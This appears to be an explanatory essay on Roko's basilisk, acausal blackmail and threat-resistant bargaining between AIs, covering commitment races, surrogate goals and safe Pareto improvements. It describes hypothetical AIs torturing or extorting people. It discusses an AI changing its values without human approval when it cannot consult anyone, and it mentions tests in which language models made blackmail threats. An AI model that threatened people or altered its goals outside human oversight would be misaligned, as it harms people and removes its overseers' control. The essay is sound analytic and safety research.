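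Yudkowsky replied by calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Within hours he deleted Roko's post, writing that it had caused some readers psychological damage, and he banned the subject from the site for several years. The name comes from another user, who had compared the idea to the "basilisk" in a short story by David Langford, an image that kills anyone who sees it.

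Many outsiders took the ban as proof that people on LessWrong believed the argument. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that some variant might work, and he thought nobody would benefit from reading about it. According to RationalWiki, he also called deleting the post "a huge mistake".

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, points out that other users promptly rejected Roko's argument. It also explains that Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, although he is commonly said to have been trying to frighten people into donating. When a commenter said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob". He wanted developers to give the AI a goal that would keep it from punishing people this way.

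In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 72% of the 1,469 who answered thought the argument was incorrect, 23% thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 5% thought it was simply correct. About a tenth of that 5% had also said they didn't know what the argument was. In a separate question, 94% of respondents said they had never worried about it or had worried for an hour at most.

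### Why indifference is not an answer

Retellings often leave out that the AI is benevolent. IFLScience includes this, but The Conversation describes an all-powerful AI that might punish people for eternity if they don't help create it, which sounds like an AI that hates people. Roko's AI would torture people only because a policy of doing so had made something good happen sooner, not because it took pleasure in suffering.

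An AI that is indifferent to people could reason in the same way, because an AI with almost any open-ended goal would gain from having existed sooner. For a paperclip maximiser, even one extra month may be worth more than the resources needed to torture a few people. So saying that most AIs would be indifferent to people does not answer the basilisk argument.

Benevolence makes the argument weaker, because a benevolent AI counts torture as a serious harm. Roko thought a utilitarian AI might accept that harm to save more lives. Yudkowsky put the chance that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at "~0", and said he would build a different AI if he expected a design to do this. An AI that acted on humanity's considered wishes would punish people this way only if it concluded that humanity wanted it to. An indifferent AI would not have these reasons to avoid torture, so that version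 of the argument is more important to test.

For either version to give somebody a reason to comply, the following would all have to be true.

1. The AI could punish that person, or a copy whose suffering matters to them.
2. It would carry out the punishment although the past is fixed.
3. The person knows enough about the AI for their choice to depend on what it would really do.
4. The threat would help bring the AI into existence.
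5. The person would give in.
6. Other possible AIs would not make opposite demands that cancel this one out.

### Can the AI reach you?

If you are alive when the AI arrives, it could punish you directly, but if you have died, it would need to make a copy of you to punish. RationalWiki objects that the information needed to reconstruct a dead person would no longer exist. That is probably true for an exact copy, but an AI might build a rough likeness of someone who left a lot of writing and video.

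People disagree about whether an exact copy of you would be you or a separate person. Those who think it would be you fear its pain as their own. If it would be a separate person, the threat could still matter, because you might care about the copy as you would about a twin, and the AI wouldn't need a copy to punish people who are still alive. RationalWiki therefore overstates its case when it says the whole argument becomes meaningless on this second view.

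A related argument is that you might already be a simulation inside the AI. Stuart Armstrong published a version of this argument a few months before Roko's post, though Roko didn't use it. But an AI that has records of what you did doesn't need to simulate you to find out whether you helped. A simulated person also can't help build the AI, so their choice would matter only through its connection with the original person's choice, which again requires the original person to know what the AI would do.

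Doubts about copies are therefore a good reply for people who expect to die before a superintelligence exists, but not for everyone.

### Why punish anyone after the fact?

The most common objection in 2010 was that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had already done. The torture would use only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but the AI would have no reason to use even that much without some benefit.

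This objection is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory, but it is less clear otherwise. An updateless AI might punish people because it is following a policy that looked good from an earlier point of view, which is also why it would pay God the $5. Yudkowsky accepts that most theories that allow cooperation between copies also cast doubt on the objection.

An AI that starts with causal decision theory might also change itself into an agent that carries out its threats, so that others will believe its future threats. But this gives it no reason to carry out threats against people who made their decisions before the change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a similar limit in a problem called retro blackmail, in which a blackmailer decides whether to blackmail an AI by predicting its behavior from a copy of its original code. The AI would do better if it always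 refused blackmail. But a causal decision theorist won't rewrite itself to refuse in this case, because the blackmailer already has a copy of the original code, which the rewrite wouldn't change.

Horosphere, a LessWrong user who has argued that the basilisk may work on humans, replies that an AI might learn a timeless decision theory before it becomes superintelligent, and would then have no reason to abandon it. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would make decisions, so the original objection makes the basilisk less likely but doesn't rule it out.

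### Can you know what the AI would do?

Newcomb's problem shows what is missing if we put the AI in the woman's place and you in the predictor's. The million dollars stands for your help, which the AI gets only if you predict that it will punish people who don't help. The extra $1,000 stands for what the AI saves by not punishing anyone. If your prediction is no better than a coin flip, the AI does best to take both, accepting whatever help it gets and punishing nobody.

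We can write this as a formula. Let *G* be the value of your help to the AI, and *C* the average cost of the punishments its policy requires. Let *h*₁ be the probability that you help if its policy is to punish, and *h*₀ the probability that you help if it isn't. By choosing to punish, the AI gains

*G*(*h*₁ − *h*₀) − *C*.

Suppose one reader in a thousand is frightened enough to help, and would be just as frightened whether or not the AI would really punish anyone. Then *h*₁ and *h*₀ are both 0.001, so the AI gets the same amount of help either way, and punishing the other 999 readers would only use up resources. The AI may therefore have no reason to punish anyone even if some people do comply.

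Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2014. A blackmailing AI would want you to believe its threat but would prefer not to use resources carrying it out. It would have a reason to follow through only if you could tell a real threat from a bluff. He thought nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

The best reply is that the prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. In Newcomb's problem, 50.05% accuracy was enough. If the AI gains a million times more from your help than it loses by punishing you, *h*₁ only has to exceed *h*₀ by more than one in a million. Horosphere adds that you only need to understand the part of a superintelligent mind that decides whether to punish you, and that part's reasoning might be simple enough for a human to follow. Similarly, the forum post *acausal normalcy* argues that agents can reach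 acausal agreements in general by working through arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes far less computing power than a full simulation.

You can predict what a calculator will show without knowing how its chips work, but only by doing the whole sum. Someone who concludes that the AI would punish people because punishment would make them help has done only the first few steps of the AI's reasoning. The AI can also consider whether anyone could have detected a bluff, how rival AIs would respond, and many questions that no human has thought of. Any of these could change its decision.

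Horosphere considers whether the AI might follow the human's reasoning in a walled-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. Horosphere answers that if the AI can logically discard the reasoning, the human must have been wrong to accept it. That seems right, but it doesn't help the case for the basilisk, because a human can't check whether they have made this mistake.

Nobody can prove that *h*₁ and *h*₀ are exactly equal. People who understand decision theory well might be slightly more afraid if the threat were real, but the difference could also go the other way. The fear seems to depend mainly on the person. In the 2016 survey, people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk. This is a good reason to expect the idea to distress some people, but it isn't evidence about what an AI would do.

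Thinking about the basilisk for a long time doesn't give people the knowledge they would need to predict it, though some worry that it has made them targets. Alice could predict Bob because she had his code, but nobody has the code of a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

### Would fear get the AI built?

Even if people believed the threat, it might not help the AI. Someone who expected a machine to torture people would have an excellent reason to stop anyone from building it, as Roko concluded. Most people also lack the skills to speed up AI research, and companies already have commercial reasons to pursue it.

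In the 2016 survey, people who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky founded. But their donations came to only $6,601, about 5% of the total, roughly what one would expect from their share of the respondents. The survey's author warned that a single false answer could distort these figures, and suspected that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk.

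A more ordinary version of the threat doesn't need acausal reasoning. If a group announced that it was building an AI to punish everyone who refused to join, some people might join out of fear, much as people join a coup that seems to be winning. One commenter pointed out that many people would first have to agree to build this strangely menacing machine, when they could agree to build a different one or none at all. Horosphere replied that nobody would have to intend the punishment, because an AI built for other reasons might adopt the policy afterwards. But without an announcement, people would have to guess what the AI will do.

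### Giving in is a choice

As with any threat, the AI gains only if enough people give in to make up for the resources it uses to punish the rest. If you would refuse whatever the AI's policy was, *h*₁ and *h*₀ are both zero and the AI gains nothing by threatening you. Several people on LessWrong have therefore said that you partly control whether acausal blackmail works on you, and they recommend deciding that it won't.

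Horosphere doubts that this is always possible, because a person might feel compelled to give in when the threatened harm is bad enough. Refusing also might not fully protect you. If the AI applied a single policy to everyone, it might punish you for refusing because that policy had worked on other people.

That is a fair objection to the claim that a private decision makes you safe. But it works only if other people's choices depend on the AI's real policy, and they know no more about that policy than you do. It also doesn't give you a reason to comply on principle, since each person who gives in makes such threats slightly more attractive. The next section discusses whether powerful agents can refuse all threats and convince others that they will.

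### Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, calls the argument "a sort of a transhumanist Pascal's Wager", and a journal article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats it as a kind of implicit religion. Pascal argued for believing in God because of the chance of an infinite reward. The classic reply is the *many-gods objection*, which is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing in the wrong god or out of self-interest, and the wager gives no way to choose between these possibilities.

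The same reply works against the basilisk. Let *p* be the probability that an AI will punish you if you don't help it but spare you if you do. Let *r* be the probability that an AI will punish you if you do help but spare you if you don't. If the punishment is as bad as *H* and helping costs you *L*, helping is worthwhile only if

(*p* − *r*)*H* > *L*.

Suppose *H* is a billion, *L* is 50 and *p* is one in a million. If *r* is 0.9 in a million, helping prevents an expected harm of 100, which is more than the 50 you lose by helping. If *r* is 1.1 in a million, helping adds an expected harm of 100, and you also lose the 50. The right choice depends on a difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate even roughly. Increasing the threatened harm doesn't settle the choice, because it multiplies the expected harm from helping and from not helping alike.

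Horosphere argues that the two probabilities are not equal, because nearly any AI would want to exist and few would want people to prevent their existence. Many more people have heard of the basilisk than of its opposite, which might make the basilisk's policy a natural one for an AI to choose. And unlike the gods in Pascal's wager, a superintelligence is something many people expect to see built on Earth.

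These points do make the basilisk less arbitrary than an invented god. But a rival AI could make the opposite demand without opposing its own existence. If two different AIs are possible, each has a reason to want its own creation and to discourage people from helping the other. A donation that makes one more likely may make the other less likely. Another LessWrong user, interstice, suggested that AIs might also punish people who had given in to extortion, to discourage it.

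Horosphere answers that the possible AIs could cooperate and make a single demand that suits nearly all of them, such as that people build some superintelligence as soon as possible. This can't be ruled out, but the AIs would also have to reach the agreement without contact, and the one that came to exist would have to spend resources on punishments that mostly benefited AIs that never existed. Any AI that cared about people would have a reason not to join.

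One commenter argued that there might be 10^100 or more possible beings to bargain with, so any particular one should have almost no influence on what you do. Horosphere objected that this treats all of them as equally likely. The objection is correct, and the same problem affects attempts to show that cruel AIs are rare by counting possible minds. The many-gods reply doesn't depend on equal probabilities, because it claims only that we can't tell whether the possible beings, taken together, give us more reason to comply or to refuse.

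Unlike refusing Pascal's wager, refusing the basilisk also removes part of the danger, because an acausal blackmailer has a reason to punish people only if its policy influences them. God's existence doesn't depend on whether anyone accepts the wager. Pascal's God can also offer an infinite reward, but an AI with limited energy and time can inflict only a finite punishment.

### How firmly does the argument fail?

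The modelling premise fails most clearly for humans as they are now. People can't inspect a future superintelligence, don't know how it will make decisions, and can't tell one that would punish them from one that would let them worry but never act. This argument depends on what people know and isn't a mathematical proof. Two AIs that could read each other's code might be in a very different position.

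The many-gods reply is almost as strong, because a person who wanted to comply would have no good way to tell which AI to help or how. This reply would weaken if someone found convincing evidence that future AIs would all make the same demand. The objection that the AI gains nothing by punishing people afterwards is much less certain, since it depends on an unsettled dispute about decision theory. Doubts about whether a copy of you would be you depend on a similarly unsettled dispute about personal identity, and they don't apply to people who are still alive when the AI arrives.

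Yudkowsky has said that he knows of other obstacles he has chosen not to publish, but readers can't evaluate arguments they haven't seen. Horosphere would accept a very powerful counterargument but thinks nobody has produced one. That standard may be too high. Complying makes sense only if it reliably reduces the risk of punishment, and nobody has shown that it does, so the case against complying doesn't require proof that no AI will ever punish anyone. An AI might still hurt people out of spite or on its owner's orders, but obeying an imagined demand would not protect anyone from that.

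## Can powerful agents make themselves immune to threats?

Two superintelligences might be able to read each other's code, which people cannot do with a future AI. That would make both their threats and their refusals to give in more believable. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently rational agents would ignore blackmail, and that blackmailers would know this and so not threaten them. If he is right, an AI that cared about people could protect them from being taken hostage without having to fight, and an AI indifferent to people would lose one of its few reasons to torture anyone.

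### Why refusing can pay

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case with an example in which a blackmailer knows a secret that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if published. She writes a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly what the target will do, and she starts the program only if she expects the target to pay.

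Followers of causal and evidential decision theory both pay, because once the letter arrives, losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails them. A functional decision theorist compares policies instead. If its policy is to pay, it gets blackmailed and loses $1,000, but if it is to refuse, the blackmailer never starts the program and it loses nothing. It would therefore refuse even after receiving the letter.

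The policy also works against a blackmailer who makes mistakes, up to a point. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusing then loses $900 on average, which is still better than losing $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100, and the functional decision theorist would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake.)

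The same test applies to threats in general. Suppose a target loses 100 if it gives in to a threat and 1,000 if the threat is carried out. A share *f* of possible threateners will threaten the target whatever its policy is, and will punish it if it refuses. The others threaten only targets that give in. All of them threaten a target that gives in, so it loses 100 per threatener. A target that refuses loses an average of 1,000*f* per possible threatener, so refusing is better only if *f* is below 10%. The average loss from refusing is 20 if *f* is 2% and 200 if *f* is 20%.

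The threshold is the harm from giving in divided by the harm threatened, so refusal becomes less reliable as the threat gets worse. If the threatened torture is a million times worse than giving in, refusal is the worse policy when more than one threatener in a million is committed.

But giving in may create new threateners. If it doubled their number, it would cost the target 200 instead of 100, and the threshold would rise to 20%. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on a website about s-risks, says the strongest effect on the target is that giving in encourages further extortion, and suggests this may explain why so many people feel they shouldn't give in.

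An AI might threaten a target that never gives in for several reasons. It might be spiteful and value carrying out the threat for its own sake. It might wrongly predict that the target will give in. Or it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who refuses before it learned anything about this target. That policy could benefit the AI if most targets give in, and one forum participant pointed out that humans often do. Governments negotiate with terrorists, and film heroes surrender to save a hostage. If AIs learned the same habit from people, the few that refused might be punished under such a policy.

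### Giving in some of the time

A target can give in to threats some of the time, rather than always or never. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a LessWrong post, starts from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average. If the proposer demands $9, the probability is slightly below 5/9. Demanding more than $5 therefore always leaves the proposer worse off on average, but the responder still accepts most offers that are only slightly unfair.

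A proposer can exploit this rule if they can make a second offer. A proposer who demands $9, gets it about half the time, and offers an even split whenever the responder refuses will average about $7. The responder could ignore all second offers, but it would miss honest ones, such as one from someone who has just discovered that their other options are worse than they thought.

The rule also helps much less against torture, because the break-even probability depends on what the threatener could gain and lose. Someone who demands $6 instead of $5 gains $1 if the demand is accepted and loses $5 if it is refused, so the demand breaks even if it has a 5/6 chance of being accepted. In the earlier hostage example, the extortionist lost so little by carrying out the torture that threats would become profitable if the target gave in to more than about one in 100,000, so the target could almost never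 give in.

### Commitment races

If an agent benefits from committing to a policy before others choose theirs, every agent has a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what could go wrong when agents judge every option purely by its expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face it. Such an agent will usually give in to a believable threat, because giving in is now its best option. It will also threaten anyone it expects to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards and bullies.

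In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Similarly, two AIs that each want to commit first may do so before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other.

An agent commits "first" if it does so before it learns or works out what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. An AI could therefore weaken its own position by thinking about what a distant rival would do before making its own commitment.

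In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into a war.

Two standard definitions of a fair deal, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, can differ considerably. Suppose two AIs, A and B, can share a project in which B gets 100 as long as A takes no more than 50. Each unit A takes beyond 50 reduces B's share by two, so B gets nothing if A takes 100. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains, which gives A 50 and B 100. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so each gets about 67. If A will fight for 67 and B will fight for 100, no deal satisfies both,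 even though each believes it is only resisting coercion.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. He argued that a sensible agent would accept unfair demands just rarely enough that making them is unprofitable, as in the ultimatum game. But he agreed that there is an underlying problem he doesn't know how to solve. Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory.

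The main objection to Yudkowsky's answer is that a threatener may have committed itself when it expected the target to follow some other policy, even though it would be foolish to commit to threatening an agent that it knew would refuse. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* adds that threateners and targets face the same choice, since each wants to fix its own policy so that the other will adapt to it. Something else has to break the tie, such as cooperation between targets, but the commenter notes that threateners have possible tie-breakers too.

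Kokotajlo has since become fairly optimistic, though he still considers the problem one of his top priorities. He argues that bullying wastes resources if many others refuse to give in, and could lead them to gang up on the bully. An AI could also avoid thinking in detail about hostile agents until it had settled on a good way to bargain. He expects that AIs as competent at this as humans would most likely argue, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up a stable government. That seems more plausible than permanent war, but even a single war between AIs could cause terrible suffering.

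### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent that ignores threats needs to distinguish them from other unpleasant warnings. Someone who makes a threat, in the relevant sense, would rather not carry out the harm. A mortgage lender that warns of repossession isn't making a threat in this sense, because repossessing the house gets its money back, and it would do so whether or not the warning influenced anyone. A borrower who ignored every unpleasant warning, including this one, and didn't pay would soon lose their house.

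This distinction depends on a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened if nobody had tried to influence anybody. Suppose one AI supplies another with electricity and says it will stop unless the other pays double. This is a threat if the baseline is that the supply continues at the old price, but a hard bargain if the baseline is that neither owes the other anything. The two AIs' preferences don't determine which baseline is right, and nobody has found a definition that all powerful agents would have reason to accept. The supplier might even have offered cheap electricity so that it could later threaten to cut it off.

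Threateners can also disguise themselves. A driver who never gives in to threats will still swerve to avoid a boulder, because the boulder isn't trying to influence anyone. Threateners therefore have a reason to make themselves more like boulders, for instance by removing their ability to change their minds or by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate, as companies often do with customer service staff.

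The LessWrong post's reply is that the target should consider where the boulder came from. It should swerve if the boulder fell by itself, but not if someone rolled it down the hill because they expected drivers to swerve. This removes the incentive to roll boulders, provided the target can find out who rolled them. An AI that training happened to make spiteful is like a boulder that fell by itself, while one that made itself spiteful to extort others is like a boulder that someone rolled. By the time the target meets either AI, it might be unable to tell which kind it is facing.

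### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about agents that can influence each other only through reasoning. In *acausal normalcy*, he argues that bargaining with distant civilisations one at a time is inefficient, and that an agent does better to work out what they value in general and produce that, so that many reward it at once. Widely shared norms would then matter more than any one extortionist's demands. If most civilisations disliked extortion, an extortionist could lose more by offending them than it gained from its target.

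Critch wrote the post partly to reassure people. He has proved some theorems about when acausal trade is feasible, and he doesn't believe the subject contains any powerful, dangerous ideas that survive clear, careful reasoning. But he doesn't claim that acausal norms will make AI safe.

One critic found the arguments unpersuasive and wasn't sure what "normal" meant. A civilisation that spent most of its resources on deals with others it could never meet would look quite strange from outside. Another critic compared humanity to explorers entering a jungle whose inhabitants may have their own norms, which won't necessarily protect newcomers. Horosphere suggested that superintelligences might agree not to torture one another but give humans no more protection than we give the microbes we kill with soap.

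Norms tend to protect those who can offer something in return, so Critch's argument gives humans less security than it gives superintelligences. But leaving humans out of such an agreement doesn't give an AI a reason to torture them. People wash their hands to get rid of microbes, not to make them suffer. An AI would still need one of the other reasons, such as wanting to influence an agent that cares about people.

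### Surrogate goals

Since refusal may fail, some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats less harmful. One method is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal it adopts so that others will threaten something harmless instead of what it really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this method in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Yudkowsky's decoy term *W* was a similar idea.

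Before anyone threatens it, the guardian in the hostage example could adopt a surrogate goal of keeping a million worthless plates intact. If someone then threatened to smash the plates, the guardian would be just as willing to give up territory as if they had threatened to torture a million people.

The extortionist can now choose between two threats that are equally likely to work. If smashing plates takes slightly fewer resources than torturing people, or is less likely to start a war, the extortionist will threaten the plates. When the guardian gives in, it loses the same territory as before. When it refuses, the extortionist breaks some plates and nobody gets hurt. The surrogate goal therefore removes most of the harm from failed threats, but it doesn't make the guardian immune to threats.

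For this to work, the extortionist has to believe that the guardian will give in to threats against plates as readily as to threats against people. If it suspects a trick, it will go back to threatening people. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains that the guardian doesn't need to change its values broadly, as long as its policy for responding to threats treats both kinds alike. The guardian also shouldn't start spending resources to protect plates from ordinary accidents.

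DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Some safety rules could prevent an AI from adopting one, such as a rule against changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases in which the AI can't consult anyone.

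A surrogate goal is no help against an AI that wants people to suffer, because that AI would lose something by switching to plates.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a class of methods that Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe one changes how agents bargain so that nobody does worse than before, whatever strategies they were going to use. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

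For example, suppose A and B each send a delegate to divide a resource worth 100. Each delegate can demand 60 or offer an equal share. These are the results, with A's first:

| | B demands | B shares |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −50, −50 | 60, 40 |
| A shares | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If both demand, they fight, and each loses 50. Suppose A and B agree that their delegates will bargain exactly as before, but that if both demand, they will settle for 10 each instead of fighting. The other three results stay the same, so the agreement can't hurt either side.

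The agreement's benefit depends on the delegates acting "exactly as before." In the original game, demanding is worthwhile only if the other side demands less than 10% of the time. If both sides demand 10% of the time, they fight 1% of the time and average 49 each. The agreement turns those fights into settlements and raises the average to 49.6. But the milder penalty also makes demanding worthwhile whenever the other side demands less than 25% of the time. If the delegates take advantage of this and both demand 25% of the time, they average only 47.5, which is less than the 49 they would average without the agreement.

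An AI might therefore refuse to join if it expects the agreement to make its rival greedier. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could prevent this. Under the weaker one, an agent's demands can't depend on whether the other side joins the agreement. Under the stricter one, they also can't depend on whether the agent expected the other side to join. Researchers don't yet know whether the stricter condition is necessary.

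The two sides also have to choose the same improvement. In the example, A might want a settlement worth 20 to itself and 10 to B, while B wants the reverse. DiGiovanni and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with *renegotiation programs*. Each AI submits a program that first bargains as usual. If that leads to conflict and the other side has submitted the same kind of program, both programs propose better outcomes and accept one if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions, each AI has its own reasons to take part, and each does at least as well as if it had given in completely. In the table, that means each gets at least 40 instead of −50.

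DiGiovanni wants to relax or better understand those assumptions, which include conditions on what the AIs believe and what they can verify about each other. Giving both sides a reason to take part may also be harder if one of them moves first. Verification is hard in practice because an AI may be unable to prove in advance that its delegate will keep the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check afterwards. They find efficient methods for deciding whether a safe improvement exists in some settings, but show that the problem is computationally hard in others.

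A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably would, but early AIs, or the people directing them, could make commitments that rule out such agreements before anyone has thought them through. Even a small chance of that is worth reducing if it could lead to a war fought with hostages.

### Do today's AIs reason this way?

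These defences depend on how AIs make decisions. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about situations like Newcomb's problem and put them to the language models of the time. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists accept, and others covered disputed cases. The models' answers on the disputed cases varied widely, but models that got more of the undisputed questions right tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

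That leaning would help a model cooperate with a copy of itself, but it wouldn't protect the model from blackmail. By Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, an evidential decision theorist pays the blackmailer with the program. It can also lose money to a more unusual trick. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't remove termites, so causal and functional decision theorists refuse.

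Greater intelligence might not correct such a leaning. DiGiovanni cites work by Emery Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, and suggests that the views of early AIs or their builders could therefore influence how later AIs bargain.

There is little newer evidence. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. This is an informal impression, and the models do help with some of the research. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes his plan to test models for clear mistakes, such as endorsing a commitment that needlessly rules out a safe improvement. What a model writes about a puzzle may also differ from what it does under pressure. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, small changes to the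 story greatly changed how often models made threats, and their responses to threats could easily be just as inconsistent.
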